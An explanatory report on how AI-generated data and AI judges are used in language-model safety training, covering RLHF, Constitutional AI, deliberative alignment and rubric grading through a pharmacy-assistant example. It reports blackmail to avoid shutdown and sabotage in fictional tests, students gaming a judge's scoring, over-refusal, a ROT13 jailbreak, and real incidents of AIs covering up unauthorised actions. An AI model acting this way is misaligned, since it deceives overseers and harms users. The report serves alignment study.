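# Model-Generated Data and AI Judges in Safety Training: What They Gain and the Risks of Self-Grading

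## What a model can take over from human labellers

A large language model gets most of its knowledge from pretraining, in which it learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) across a very large body of text. A pretrained model can continue a passage, but it doesn't reliably answer questions or decline the ones it should. Developers teach it to do both in a later stage called post-training. Safety training is the part of post-training that teaches a model what to refuse, when to warn and when to refer someone to a professional.

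For some years, people wrote the sample answers used in the safety training of language models, and they compared answers and marked the better one. Developers now give much of that work to other language models. Examples written by a model are called synthetic data, and preference labels or scores from a model are called AI feedback. The student is the model in training. A teacher is a model whose outputs the student trains on, and a judge is a language model that grades or compares outputs. The specification is the set of written rules or principles that the student should follow. Anthropic, which develops Claude, calls its specification a constitution.

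Much of the difficulty arises when one model fills several of these roles at once. A model that grades its own answers may approve the mistakes it tends to make.

### A medicine assistant

Suppose a pharmacy chain wants an assistant for its website and writes this rule for it:

> The assistant answers general questions about medicines, such as what a drug treats, its side effects and the doses printed on the packet. It does not give personal dosing advice without referring the user to a pharmacist or doctor.

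Three prompts show how far the rule reaches.

- "What is ibuprofen for, and what are its common side effects?" This is plainly fine, and the assistant should just answer.
- "I have kidney disease. How many ibuprofen tablets should I take tonight?" The rule plainly forbids replying with a number and no referral.
- "What's the most paracetamol an adult can take in a day? I've had a headache since yesterday." This one is borderline. The maximum is on the packet, so the question asks for a general fact, but the headache suggests that the user is about to act on the answer.

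Anthropic instructs Claude to avoid confident recommendations on legal and financial questions and to give people the facts they need to decide for themselves. *Claude's new constitution*, an Anthropic announcement from January 2026, says the company may give Claude supplementary guidelines on subjects such as medical advice.

A referral rule can also do damage if the assistant applies it everywhere. In *Claude's Constitution*, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) worry that a model taught always to recommend professional help on emotional topics, even when this doesn't help the person, would generalise to caring more about covering itself than about the person it is talking to. They present this as a risk, not a measured result. A pharmacy assistant that always answered the question about side effects with "please see your doctor" would never break the second sentence of the rule, but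 it would be useless to customers.

### Training with human labels

The recipe that later developers treated as standard comes from InstructGPT, a set of models that OpenAI made from GPT-3. For *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) hired 40 contractors based on a screening test and used their work in three steps.

The first step is supervised fine-tuning. Contractors wrote good answers to prompts, and OpenAI trained GPT-3 on those answers. The dataset held about 13,000 prompts. Some came from OpenAI's customers, but the contractors had to write others because customers seldom sent plain instructions to the raw GPT-3. The training is still next-token prediction, but on text that shows an assistant behaving well. For the kidney prompt, somebody at the pharmacy would write a reply that explains that ibuprofen can harm damaged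 kidneys and refers the user to a pharmacist, and the student model would learn to give such replies a higher probability.

Imitation trains a model on good answers but never shows it a bad one marked as bad. Comparisons provide that missing information. For about 33,000 prompts, the contractors ranked several of the model's outputs. Ranking answers is also easier than writing them. A core intuition in Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) is that both people and models can tell a good answer from a bad one far more easily than they can produce a good one.

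The rankings then train a reward model, which reads a prompt and an answer and returns a single number. Write $r(x,y)$ for the score of answer $y$ to prompt $x$, and let labellers prefer $y_w$ to $y_l$. The usual assumption is that

$$P(y_w \text{ preferred to } y_l) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l))}}$$

Equal scores give a probability of one half, and a lead of two points gives about 0.88. Training adjusts the reward model until these probabilities fit the labellers' choices. Only differences between scores are meaningful, so a score of 3 does not by itself show whether an answer is safe. If both answers to the kidney prompt name a dose and omit the referral, one still ranks above the other.

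The last step is reinforcement learning. The student answers a fresh set of prompts (about 31,000 for InstructGPT), the reward model scores the answers, and an algorithm changes the student so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Song (2026), in *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models*, a survey of how developers build this kind of data, describes the aim as making the following quantity as large as possible, on average over prompts and the student's answers:

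$$r(x,y) - \beta\,\bigl[\log p(y\mid x) - \log p_0(y\mid x)\bigr]$$

Here $p(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the student gives to an answer, and $p_0(y\mid x)$ is the probability under a fixed reference model, normally the student before this step. The second term penalizes the student for moving away from the reference, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. Song's formula assumes a perfect reward that reflects what people want. In practice, training uses the reward model instead, and the penalty is needed because a student that moves far enough from the reference will produce bad answers that score well.

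The three steps together make up reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which worked well enough to become the basis of ChatGPT. Labellers preferred the outputs of the largest InstructGPT model to those of GPT-3, which was the same size, 85% of the time (give or take 3 points). They also preferred a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. On tasks where answers should rely only on a supplied text, the InstructGPT models made things up 21% of the time, against 41% for GPT-3. The safety gains were less consistent. When asked to be respectful, the InstructGPT models produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3, but they did not improve significantly on two tests of social bias.

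Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that in training InstructGPT they aligned GPT-3 to the stated preferences of a particular group, mostly their labellers and researchers, and not to human values at large. Contractors who had produced no training data liked the results about as much as those who had, which is somewhat reassuring, but human labels were not a neutral standard even before AI judges came into use. During the reinforcement learning, the 31,000 prompts had no human labels, and every reward came from a model trained to imitate people's judgements.

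### Three jobs for a model

A model can take over writing examples, filtering or labelling them, and scoring answers during training. A developer can hand over any one of these tasks and leave the others to people.

People have handed over writing examples to models more completely than any other labelling job. A teacher model can create new prompts from a few seeds, vary existing prompts and write the answers. Lambert dates the change to the arrival of GPT-4-class models. Earlier models were too unreliable for this, but within a year or two models wrote better answers than most people could supply in quantity, except on some of the hardest reasoning problems. Datasets grew as a result. Alpaca, an early synthetic dataset from 2023, had 52,000 prompts and about 10 million tokens. By 2025, OpenThoughts 3 had more than a million samples and about 10 billion tokens.

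The pharmacy would no longer need people to write thousands of replies about ibuprofen, but someone would still have to write the rule and choose the seed prompts, and should read a sample of the output. Choosing the seeds takes judgment, because if none mentions pregnancy or small children, the teacher may produce ten thousand conversations about healthy adults. Lambert concludes that "model collapse", in which models that train on their own writing grow steadily narrower and more error-prone, comes mostly from unfiltered, repetitive text by a single model. Mixing in human data, using several teachers and filtering hard largely avoid it.

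Filtering and labelling happen after the examples exist and before the student trains on them. As a filter, the judge discards a teacher's reply that names a dose but omits the referral. As a labeller, it reads two replies to the same prompt and picks one, producing a preference pair like those from InstructGPT's contractors. A reward model can learn from these pairs just as it would from human ones. When AI feedback replaces human feedback in this way, the method is called reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), a term from Anthropic's work on Constitutional AI, in which the judge uses written principles to compare answers.

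Models have taken over only part of preference labelling. Lambert reports that academic studies find AI preference labels do about as well as human ones, yet the leading companies still treat their human preference data as a competitive advantage. Some later work sends the hard cases to people and the rest to an AI judge. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human labels are "high-noise and low-bias" and AI labels the reverse, though "low-bias" may be generous, since contractors working from the same instructions will share some leanings. The paracetamol prompt shows why the difference matters. If a tired contractor clicks the wrong reply, other contractors' labels will mostly cancel the error. A judge that mistakes the prompt for a request for personal dosing advice will do so nearly every time, and the student model will learn to withhold a figure that is printed on the packet. More labels from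 that judge will only reinforce the error. So people still instruct the judge, label a sample themselves to test it against, and decide what the rule means where their labels and the judge's disagree.

In the third job, the judge scores the student's answers during reinforcement learning, either directly or through a reward model trained on its labels. Developers often give the judge a rubric, a checklist for the particular prompt. For the kidney prompt, the judge might check whether the reply mentions the danger to the kidneys, refers the user to a pharmacist or doctor, and avoids giving a number of tablets as if that were a full answer. Lambert traces the spread of rubrics to late 2024 and 2025, when developers wanted to extend reinforcement learning to questions whose answers a program can't check.

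Errors do more harm when a model scores replies during training than when it filters data. A bad example that slips past a filter adds only itself to a fixed dataset, but the student can repeatedly exploit a scoring error because training reinforces whatever earns points. If the judge gives full marks to any reply containing the words "ask your pharmacist", the student may learn to recommend a dose to the user with kidney disease and add those words at the end. People therefore have to read transcripts during the run, as well as check the judge beforehand, and be willing to stop the run.

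Current practice combines model and human work. Claude uses the constitution to produce training conversations, responses and rankings of responses, all of which Anthropic can use to train later Claude models. In its September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reports training on synthetic data from other models and also engaging paid workers for preference selection, safety evaluation and adversarial testing, which means trying to provoke bad behaviour. Models have also helped write the rules. The constitution's title page credits "several Claude models" as authors, alongside Askell and the other people who wrote it.

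### How close the judge is to the student

When Claude ranks answers used to train the next Claude, the two models have a lot in common, though how much varies.

| Relation of judge to student | What they share | In the pharmacy's case |
|---|---|---|
| Same weights | Everything except the prompt | The assistant grades its own replies |
| Same base model | Pretraining, but not all later training | Two fine-tuned versions of one open model, one replying and one grading |
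| Same family | A developer, with much of its data and methods | A developer's largest model grades its small, cheap one |
| Different developer, similar training | Much of the same web text, perhaps each other's outputs | A rival company's model grades the assistant |

The top row is the purest form of self-grading. Song gives the example of self-rewarding language models, which judge their own outputs and assign their own rewards in each round of training. Ordinary RLHF already belongs in the second row, because developers usually build the reward model from the same fine-tuned model they are about to train. In RLHF, human labels provided an outside check, but with AI feedback the labels may also come from a related model.

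Using a judge closely related to the student might help because the developer's own best model is often a very capable judge and has already learned the specification, so it can apply fine points that an outside judge would get wrong. It might hurt because the two models share blind spots. If both absorbed the mistaken idea that ibuprofen is safe for people with weak kidneys, the judge will approve that claim when the student makes it. Judges also tend to rate their own outputs above equally good ones from elsewhere, a bias called self-preference, and Song reports that it extends to a judge's whole model family.

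Song repeats a remedy from earlier work, using a judge from a different model family. How independent that judge is depends on how the student model was trained. Lambert notes that makers of smaller open models commonly train them on the outputs of large commercial ones. If a pharmacy fine-tunes one of these smaller models and uses the corresponding commercial model as the judge, the student has been trained on its judge's outputs, even though the two models come from different developers.

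## Generating safety examples and rewards from written rules

To train a student model to follow written rules, developers must turn the rules into answers for it to imitate or scores for it to raise. Two published methods produce both from the rules with very few human labels. In Anthropic's Constitutional AI (2022), a model used written principles to correct and compare answers, but the student trained only on the results. OpenAI's deliberative alignment (December 2024) also teaches the student the rules themselves.

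### Constitutional AI

The assistant Anthropic had earlier trained with RLHF to be helpful and harmless was evasive. Contractors had rewarded replies like "I can't answer that" to harmful prompts, and after one such prompt the assistant could keep dodging questions for the rest of the conversation. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) set out to train an assistant that would explain its refusals, and to do so without human labels for harm.

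"Constitutional AI: Harmlessness from AI Feedback" describes a method that began with a model trained on human feedback only to be helpful. The model answered about 183,000 prompts meant to draw out harmful replies. People had written 42,496 of these, and a pretrained model wrote the rest from examples. In one example, a user wants to hack into a neighbour's wifi and the model recommends an app. The model is then instructed to identify ways in which its reply was harmful, unethical or illegal, and it writes that the hack would invade the neighbour's privacy and might be against the law. Finally, it is instructed to rewrite the reply without the harmful content, and the new version advises against the hack.

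Each principle was a pair of instructions, one for the critique and one for the revision. The researchers wrote 16 principles, many of them similar, and admit that they chose them ad hoc. The pipeline ran four rounds of critique and revision on each prompt, drawing a principle at random for each round. The researchers then fine-tuned a pretrained model on each revised answer paired with its original prompt, leaving out the critiques. They mixed in ordinary answers from the helpful model so that the new model would stay useful.

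The first revision usually removed most of the harm. Later revisions kept raising the harmlessness score, which came from a reward model trained on human labels, but lowered the helpfulness score. Many of the critiques were inaccurate or overstated, and large models did almost as well when prompted to revise without writing a critique first.

Before using a model to label preferences, Bai and colleagues tested whether models could pick the better of two answers. Models did so well over 90% of the time on 221 older pairs, so the team wrote 217 harder ones, mostly about subtle harms. On the combined set, large models that reasoned step by step before choosing approached the accuracy of reward models trained on several hundred thousand human labels.

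To produce the training labels, the fine-tuned student wrote two answers to each harmful prompt. A judge, typically a plain pretrained model, received the conversation, a principle and the two answers as options A and B. One principle told it to choose what a "wise, ethical, polite and friendly person" would be more likely to say. The researchers recorded the probability that the judge gave to each option and rescaled the two so that they add up to one. The label for A is then

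$$q = \frac{p(A)}{p(A)+p(B)}$$

This is a soft label, and soft labels worked much better than hard ones. If $q$ is 0.7, the reward model should learn that A wins about 70% of the time. Under the usual formula for turning scores into preferences, the best-fitting gap between the two scores is $\log\frac{q}{1-q}$, which is 0.8 points for a label of 0.7 and 4.6 points for a label of 0.99. A hard label of 1 has no best-fitting gap, because training can always reduce the error further by pushing the scores apart.

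When the judge reasoned step by step, its reasoning usually included a verdict, so $q$ was close to 0 or 1. The researchers therefore clamped $q$ between 0.4 and 0.6, which caps the best-fitting gap at 0.4 points. Without the clamp, the student learned to give more extreme answers.

People still wrote the principles and the worked examples in the judge's prompt. They also supplied the 135,296 helpfulness comparisons used to train the reward model, alongside 182,831 AI comparisons for harmlessness. In the final evaluation, crowdworkers talked to two models at once and picked the better reply at each turn, making about 18,400 comparisons. They found the finished models less harmful than models trained with human labels for harm, with little loss of helpfulness. The finished models were also almost never evasive. A student trained only on revisions, in the supervised stage, was still more harmful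 than one trained by RLHF with human labels for harm.

The comparison is biased towards Constitutional AI, though, for a reason that Bai and colleagues describe. In the final evaluation, crowdworkers were told to prefer an answer that explained its objection over an evasive one if both were equally harmless. The labellers for the older kind of model had no such instruction and probably rewarded evasion. So some of the gain may come from asking for explanations instead of evasion, which Anthropic could also have asked of human labellers. The AI judge did make it cheaper to change the criteria, because Anthropic could rewrite a few principles and run the judge again instead of collecting new human labels.

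With too much training, the student model became harsh or padded its replies to hostile prompts with stock comfort such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for". The team rewrote the principles to discourage accusatory and overreactive answers. This seemed to help, though they judged the effect only by reading samples.

Anthropic's rules have since grown from that short list into a long document. Axios' *How Anthropic teaches Claude to be "good"* (2026) described the January 2026 update as part of Anthropic's bet that teaching models to reason about values, and not only to follow guardrails, will be safer and last longer than rushing to release products.

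### Deliberative alignment

In the original Constitutional AI, the student model has to work out the rules from answers and scores. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) argues that this indirect learning wastes data and misplaces the boundary between what a model refuses and what it answers. It also identifies a second problem, which is that ordinary chat models start answering at once and so have no time to think. OpenAI designed its method for the o-series models, such as o1, which write out their reasoning in ordinary language (a chain of thought) before they answer.

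OpenAI starts with a reasoning model trained to be helpful, without any safety data. Each training prompt belongs to a safety category for which OpenAI has written rules. The pipeline puts those rules in the system prompt, the text a model receives before the user's message. The model then writes its reasoning and an answer, and its reasoning tends to refer to the rules because they are in the prompt. A judge that also has the rules scores each result, and the pipeline drops those with low scores.

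Next, the pipeline deletes the rules. Write $s$ for the rules, $x$ for the user's prompt, $c$ for the reasoning and $y$ for the answer. The model produced $c$ and $y$ with the rules present, so they come from $p_0(c,y\mid s,x)$. Fine-tuning then raises

$$\log p(c,y\mid x)$$

in which $s$ no longer appears. Because the reasoning still cites the rules, the student can predict it well only by learning what the rules are and when they apply. If the rules had stayed in the prompt, the student could have copied them from there and would have had little need to remember them.

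Deleting the rules also has practical benefits. Pathmanathan and Huang (2026), in *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*, point out that a full set of policies makes every prompt long and every reply slow, and that a model may still miss the relevant instruction. The pharmacy's rule is only two sentences long, so deleting it would save little, and the pharmacy could keep it in the prompt after training.

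In the last stage, reinforcement learning, the student answers prompts without the rules. The judge that filtered the data now supplies the reward, and it still has the rules but no longer sees the student's reasoning. *Deliberative Alignment, And The Spec*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, explains that the researchers select on the reasoning only for fine-tuning. A student rewarded for its reasoning may learn to write whatever earns a high grade. The post compares this to a history teacher who graded pupils' "reflections" on their homework, which led them to describe research they hadn't done. OpenAI still has a policy against grading reasoning in reinforcement learning, but its 2026 statement *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL* reports that the company accidentally broke this policy while training several released models.

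None of this training requires people at OpenAI to write or label answers. The paper's introduction, which *LLMs之o3* reprints with a Chinese translation, gives a reason besides cost for avoiding human labels. As models improve, fewer people are qualified to label their answers, and OpenAI would rather save those people for evaluation.

### The paracetamol question in the pipeline

One of the pharmacy's customers asks for the most paracetamol an adult can take in a day, and mentions a headache since yesterday. The pharmacy's short rule doesn't settle how to answer, so someone has to write a longer version for prompts about doses:

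> Tell anyone who asks the maximum dose printed on the packet. Do not work out a dose for a particular user. If the user seems about to take the medicine, also suggest checking with a pharmacist or doctor.

The pipeline puts this text in the system prompt and adds the customer's question. A reasoning model then writes several replies. The table shows four possible replies and the verdict each would get from a judge that applies the rule correctly.

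| Reply | Reasoning | Answer | Filter (sees reasoning and answer) | Reward (sees the answer only) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | Every question about doses is a request for personal advice | Gives no figure and sends the user to a doctor | Drop | Low |
| Timetable | The user has a headache and needs a plan | Gives the printed maximum and says how many tablets to take, and when | Drop | Low |
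| Sound | The printed maximum is a general fact, but the user may be about to take some, so a referral belongs here too | Gives the printed maximum, warns that some cold remedies also contain paracetamol, and suggests asking a pharmacist | Keep | High |
| Lucky | The rule forbids this figure, but the user will be annoyed without it | Same as the sound reply | Drop | High |

The pipeline keeps the sound reply and deletes the rule, leaving an example with only the customer's question, the reasoning and the answer. The reasoning still mentions that printed maximums are allowed and that this customer needs a referral, so the student learns to reason this way without being shown the rule. The dataset also needs plain questions, such as the one about ibuprofen's side effects, with answers that contain no referral. Otherwise the student may add a referral to every answer.

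Because the pharmacy hides the reasoning from the judge, the judge rewards the lucky reply, which gives a good answer even though the student misread the rule and then ignored it. On the kidney question, ignoring the rule to avoid annoying the user would be dangerous. To notice this during reinforcement learning, someone has to read the reasoning without using what they find to adjust the score.

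Using the same judge for filtering and rewards also has a drawback. If the judge misclassifies the paracetamol question as a request for personal advice, the filter keeps the refusal and drops the sound reply. Reinforcement learning then rewards the student for refusing, which reinforces a mistake it might otherwise have corrected. A pharmacist could catch the problem by reading a few dozen examples before fine-tuning, including some that the filter dropped. The kept examples alone would look consistent and cautious, so the missing replies would be easy to overlook.

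### Jailbreaks, over-refusal and "highly precise adherence"

OpenAI compared o1 with GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro on two benchmarks that measure opposite kinds of failure. StrongREJECT tests whether a model refuses malicious requests that come with a jailbreak, a trick for getting round its safety training. XSTest tests whether a model mistakenly refuses harmless prompts. Neither score means much alone, because a model could get a perfect score on StrongREJECT by refusing everything, or on XSTest by answering everything. OpenAI reports that o1 resisted jailbreaks better than the other models and was also more willing to answer harmless prompts.

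A transcript in OpenAI's announcement shows how the reasoning can help. The user writes in ROT13, a simple letter-substitution code, and asks how to pay for something without the police tracing them. The user also tells the model not to print the decoded message. In its reasoning, o1 decodes the request, works out that the odd format is an attempt to get past the policy, checks the policy on helping with wrongdoing, and refuses.

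The results were good, but the Astral Codex Ten post notes that o1 scored only about 95% on the benchmark chart and that refusing bad requests in an ordinary chat is the easy part of the problem.

OpenAI describes the outcome as "highly precise adherence" to its safety policies, but its announcement gives no adherence rate. The description is based on o1's scores on internal and public safety benchmarks, which cover jailbreaks, refusals under OpenAI's content policy and over-refusal. The standard is therefore OpenAI's own policy, and the scores measure how often o1 refused or answered as the benchmarks required. They don't test whether the policy allows and prohibits the right things. If the pharmacy's rule left out a common danger, its assistant could follow the rule precisely and still give bad advice.

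The comparison with GPT-4o also mixes two changes, because o1 both reasons before it answers and was specially trained on the rules. Its reasoning would probably have exposed some jailbreaks even without that training. OpenAI's paper partly separates these effects through experiments that removed parts of the method. In these experiments, fine-tuning on reasoning about the rules gave the model a strong starting point, which reinforcement learning then refined.

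*On Deliberative Alignment*, an essay on Zvi Mowshowitz's blog, calls the method good work for everyday safety but warns that these tests used jailbreaks designed against models without it. Attackers will probably design new ones against o1's reasoning. The essay also objects that the model judges its own outputs during training, with human checks only afterwards.

### Unsafe answers left over from the base model

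OpenAI's model learned from reasoning written by a model of the same kind. A pharmacy would more likely train a small, cheap model on a strong model's reasoning. Jin, Wu and colleagues note in *Reasoning over Precedents Alongside Statutes* that open models typically lack advanced reasoning, and that researchers had not thoroughly studied how deliberative alignment works on them.

Pathmanathan and Huang used seven teacher models, the largest with 70 billion parameters, to train six student models with up to 14 billion. The teachers were given the relevant policies and reasoned about harmful and harmless prompts. An open safety classifier filtered the results, and the students trained on them without seeing the policies. Larger teachers gave safer answers but did not reliably produce safer students. Very small teachers clearly harmed their students. The 14-billion-parameter student lost about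 half of its general ability, measured on school maths and general knowledge, when it learned from a teacher with 1.5 billion parameters.

All the student models still gave some unsafe answers. When Pathmanathan and Huang sampled eight answers to each harmful prompt, many of the prompts that a student had failed on the first try got a safe answer more than half the time. The unsafe answers often included reasoning too, so the student had learned to reason about safety but didn't reliably act on that reasoning.

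The researchers then measured how far the trained student's predictions had moved from those of the same model before training. They averaged the difference over all $L$ tokens of a prompt and its answer:

$$\frac{1}{L}\sum_{l=1}^{L} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\bigl(p(\cdot\mid t_{<l})\,\|\,p_{\text{base}}(\cdot\mid t_{<l})\bigr)$$

Here $t_{<l}$ is the text so far, and $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is zero when both models give the same probabilities for the next token and grows as those probabilities move apart. The average was lower for unsafe answers, meaning that when a student gave an unsafe answer, it was predicting text much as it had before the safety training. The models' internal activations separated safe from unsafe answers more clearly than this average did.

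This suggests a remedy that needs no further training. The system generates eight answers and returns the one whose activations are least like the base model's. On three jailbreak benchmarks, this cut the attack success rate by 28% to 35% after fine-tuning and by 22% to 48% after reinforcement learning. Picking an answer at random made almost no difference, and picking the one the student was most certain of raised the success rate by 46% to 87%. After fine-tuning, the method also lowered scores by about 8% on maths and 11% on general knowledge, which is more than the minimal loss of general ability described in the abstract. The user also has to wait for eight answers, and the pharmacy has to pay for them.

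The student models were small, and the researchers trained them by adding a small set of extra weights instead of changing the whole model, which may leave more of the old behaviour in place. The findings therefore don't show how much unsafe behaviour survived in o1, but they are directly relevant to a pharmacy that uses a small open model. One safe answer to the kidney question is weak evidence, because the next customer who asks may be told how many tablets to take. The pharmacy should run each test prompt many times and read the final answer, even when the reasoning quotes the rule correctly.

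### What the examples should contain

Constitutional AI and deliberative alignment both produce examples of good behaviour on prompts that the developer thought to include. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tested which examples also improve behaviour in situations the examples don't cover. They were responding to fictional tests in which models acting on their own through email and other tools sometimes behaved very badly, with some blackmailing an engineer to avoid a shutdown. Claude 4's safety training had consisted almost entirely of chats without tools. The team concludes that in these unfamiliar situations, the model fell back on what it had learned in pretraining about how AIs behave in dramatic stories.

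The obvious fix was to train on cases similar to the test. Claude generated scenarios in which an assistant could reach its goal by unethical means, and a judge kept about 10,000 transcripts in which the assistant refused to use them. The table compares this approach with the team's other attempts, using rates averaged over tests of blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime.

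| Extra training data for Claude Sonnet 4 | Size in tokens | Rate of bad behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% |
| Cases like the test, filtered for good behaviour | 30 million | 15% |
| Cases like the test, written with extra instructions about values | about 30 million | about 3% |
| A larger set written with the extra instructions | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face an ethical dilemma | 3 million | about 1% |

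The transcripts behind the 15% figure helped surprisingly little, even though the assistant did the right thing in every one. The figure fell to 3% when the team used a technique from OpenAI's deliberative alignment. While generating the answers, the team added instructions to the system prompt, such as to be transparent and to let humans make the final decisions, and then removed them before training. In the new transcripts, the assistant tended to explain why the unethical option was wrong, whereas before it had often just ignored that option. A filter that checks only the assistant's actions would pass both kinds of transcript.

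Filtering with the reward model from Claude's own RLHF training worked even worse than filtering with the judge. Kutasov and colleagues suspect that this reward model, like Claude at the time, was poor at recognising good behaviour in such settings. If they are right, this is a measured case of a grader sharing a weakness with the model it helps train.

The advice data looks quite unlike the test. The user has the dilemma, for example because breaking a norm or avoiding oversight would help them reach a reasonable goal, and the assistant talks it through with them in an ordinary chat. Yet training on this data worked as well as training on a set of test-like cases 28 times its size. It also gave the best results on a broader automated audit of bad behaviour, where the test-like cases had barely helped. Anthropic had seen the same pattern in a released model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, where training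 on cases like the test had mainly made the test less informative. The model almost never blackmailed anyone in the test. But in situations far from its training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, the first model to get the newer kinds of data.

The pipeline for generating good advice split the constitution into sections and had Claude draft a dilemma for each, then improve the draft. Claude then answered the dilemma under instructions to follow the constitution. Finally, it reread the whole conversation alongside the relevant section and rewrote the answer to fit that section better. Skipping this final rewrite raised the rate of bad behaviour to 19%, close to the team's starting rate, while skipping the improvement of the dilemmas raised it to only 2%, which is within the margin of error. The final rewrite is much like the revision step in Constitutional AI, but it uses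 a detailed section of the constitution instead of a one-line principle. The team used Claude Sonnet 4 as the writer because the larger Claude Opus 4 was more prone to the behaviour they wanted to remove.

Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about the constitution and on stories about AIs that behave well. Models wrote these texts in the style of ordinary pretraining material, and the student learned to predict them before any chat training. In one experiment, a large set of such documents and stories cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the stories weren't about blackmail. Documents taught the facts in the constitution better than chats with the same content did. The team guesses that this is because models already learn facts from documents, whereas a chat full of unfamiliar claims may teach them that the assistant makes things up. The benefit persisted through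 later reinforcement learning, which can undo earlier training.

These results come from a few fictional scenarios and a finite audit, mostly with small and mid-sized Claude models, and the researchers say they don't fully understand why the documents work. They also found that models, even Opus 4.5, described Claude's beliefs differently from their own. Seven months later, Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Lindsey also mentions real incidents in which Claude and other AI systems attacked people's computer systems or tried to cover up actions they weren't allowed to take. This is compatible with the findings of Kutasov and colleagues, who show that some training data generalizes much better than other data but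 don't show that it generalizes reliably.

The pharmacy can still reasonably start with cases like the test. Kutasov and colleagues think direct training is sensible for narrow problems, such as a single jailbreak, and a rule about doses is fairly narrow. But the pharmacy should add examples that give the reasons for the rule. In one, a new shop employee might ask how many ibuprofen tablets a customer with kidney disease can take, and the reply would explain why the instructions on the packet don't settle the question. A short document could explain that printed doses are meant for adults without certain illnesses, so the assistant may repeat them but shouldn't adjust them. Nobody has tested whether such material helps with a rule about medicines. To find out, the pharmacy would need test prompts that look nothing like the training data, such as a carer pasting in a list of someone else's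 prescriptions.

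## Choosing how the judge grades

Constitutional AI has its judge choose between two answers, while deliberative alignment has it score one answer at a time. Many developers now use a third form, a checklist of yes/no questions about the answer. The form affects the grade. Möller and Ostermann (2026) report that a model's grades shift systematically when it gives a true/false label instead of a rating from 1 to 5, and *FairJudge* lists contradictions between single scores and pairwise choices as one of the basic faults of AI judges.

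### A choice, a score or a checklist

| Form | Question to the judge | Output | What training uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice | Which of these two replies follows the rule better? | A or B, or a probability for each | A preference pair |
| Score | How well does this reply follow the rule, from 1 to 10? | A number $s$ | A reward such as $(s-1)/9$ |
| Checklist | Does this reply refer the user to a pharmacist or doctor? (One question per criterion) | Yes or no to each question | The weighted share of criteria met |

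To choose between two answers, the judge reads the user's prompt and both answers. A typical instruction, from *Self-Consistency of the Internal Reward Models Improves Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025), tells the judge to be impartial, ignore the order and length of the answers, and end with a code for the winner.

InstructGPT's reward model uses the Bradley–Terry model to turn choices between answers into scores. It assumes that an answer's chance of beating another depends only on the gap between their scores. Training lowers the average of $-\log P(y_w \text{ beats } y_l)$ over the labelled pairs, where $y_w$ is the answer labelled the winner and $y_l$ is the other answer. A pair's loss is 0.13 if the reward model scores the winner two points higher, and 2.13 if it scores the winner two points lower. A wrong label on an obvious pair therefore has a large effect on the reward model.

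Bradley–Terry also assumes that an answer has the same score whichever answer it is compared with. If a judge prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, no set of scores can reproduce its choices. *Generative Reward Models* (Mahan, Phung and colleagues, 2024) avoids this assumption by having a language model compare the answers directly. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model picked the labelled winner 52% of the time when it had to answer at once, barely better than guessing, and 68% when it reasoned first. After training on labelled pairs, ordinary reward models and the better of the trained judges reached about 73% or 74%. On unfamiliar kinds of prompts, the trained judges did better than the reward models.

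A single score is simpler, because it can serve as the reward directly. The prompt in *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Yuan, Pang and colleagues, 2024) tells the judge to award up to five points, the first for a relevant answer and the last for one that fits the user's question perfectly. Scores vary between runs, so the researchers averaged three for each answer. They also found that many answers in their judging data received a 4. If scores cluster like that, a good reply to the kidney question may tie with one that names a dose.

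A checklist asks about one thing at a time. In Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, the reward is

$$r(x,y)=\frac{\sum_j w_j\,c_j(x,y)}{\sum_j w_j}$$

where $c_j$ is 1 if the answer meets criterion $j$ and 0 if it doesn't. The weight $w_j$ was 1.0 for an essential criterion, 0.7 for an important one, 0.3 for an optional one and 0.9 for avoiding a known pitfall.

The judge can grade the criteria one at a time or all together. A prompt in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (2026) gives it one criterion and allows only the reply "PRESENT" or "NOT_PRESENT". One in *MetaRubric* (2026) gives it the whole list and asks for a verdict and specific evidence on each item. In both, a positive verdict on a pitfall means that the answer contains the mistake, so the program has to reverse the sign. Gunjal and colleagues instead word pitfalls positively, as in "the response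 avoids misinformation", so the sign stays the same. A developer who confuses the two conventions will reward answers that contain the mistake.

Some criteria don't need a judge. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) describes a system in which a program checks criteria with a known target, such as a particular time, and a model grades the rest. The pharmacy could use a few lines of code to check whether a reply states the printed maximum for paracetamol.

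### From scores to training updates

Developers often turn scores into training updates with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). The older standard algorithm, PPO, trains a second model, typically about as large as the student, to predict the reward that the student should expect. GRPO does without that model. The student writes several answers to the same prompt, and their average score becomes the benchmark. With $G$ answers and scores $r_1,\dots,r_G$, the standardized score of answer $i$ is

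$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

Every token in answer $i$ receives the same $A_i$. If it is positive, training makes those tokens more likely, and if it is negative, less likely. Let $\rho$ be a token's new probability divided by its probability when the student wrote the answer. Apart from a penalty for drifting from the reference model, GRPO raises the average of

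$$\min\bigl(\rho A_i,\ \text{clip}(\rho,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\bigr)$$

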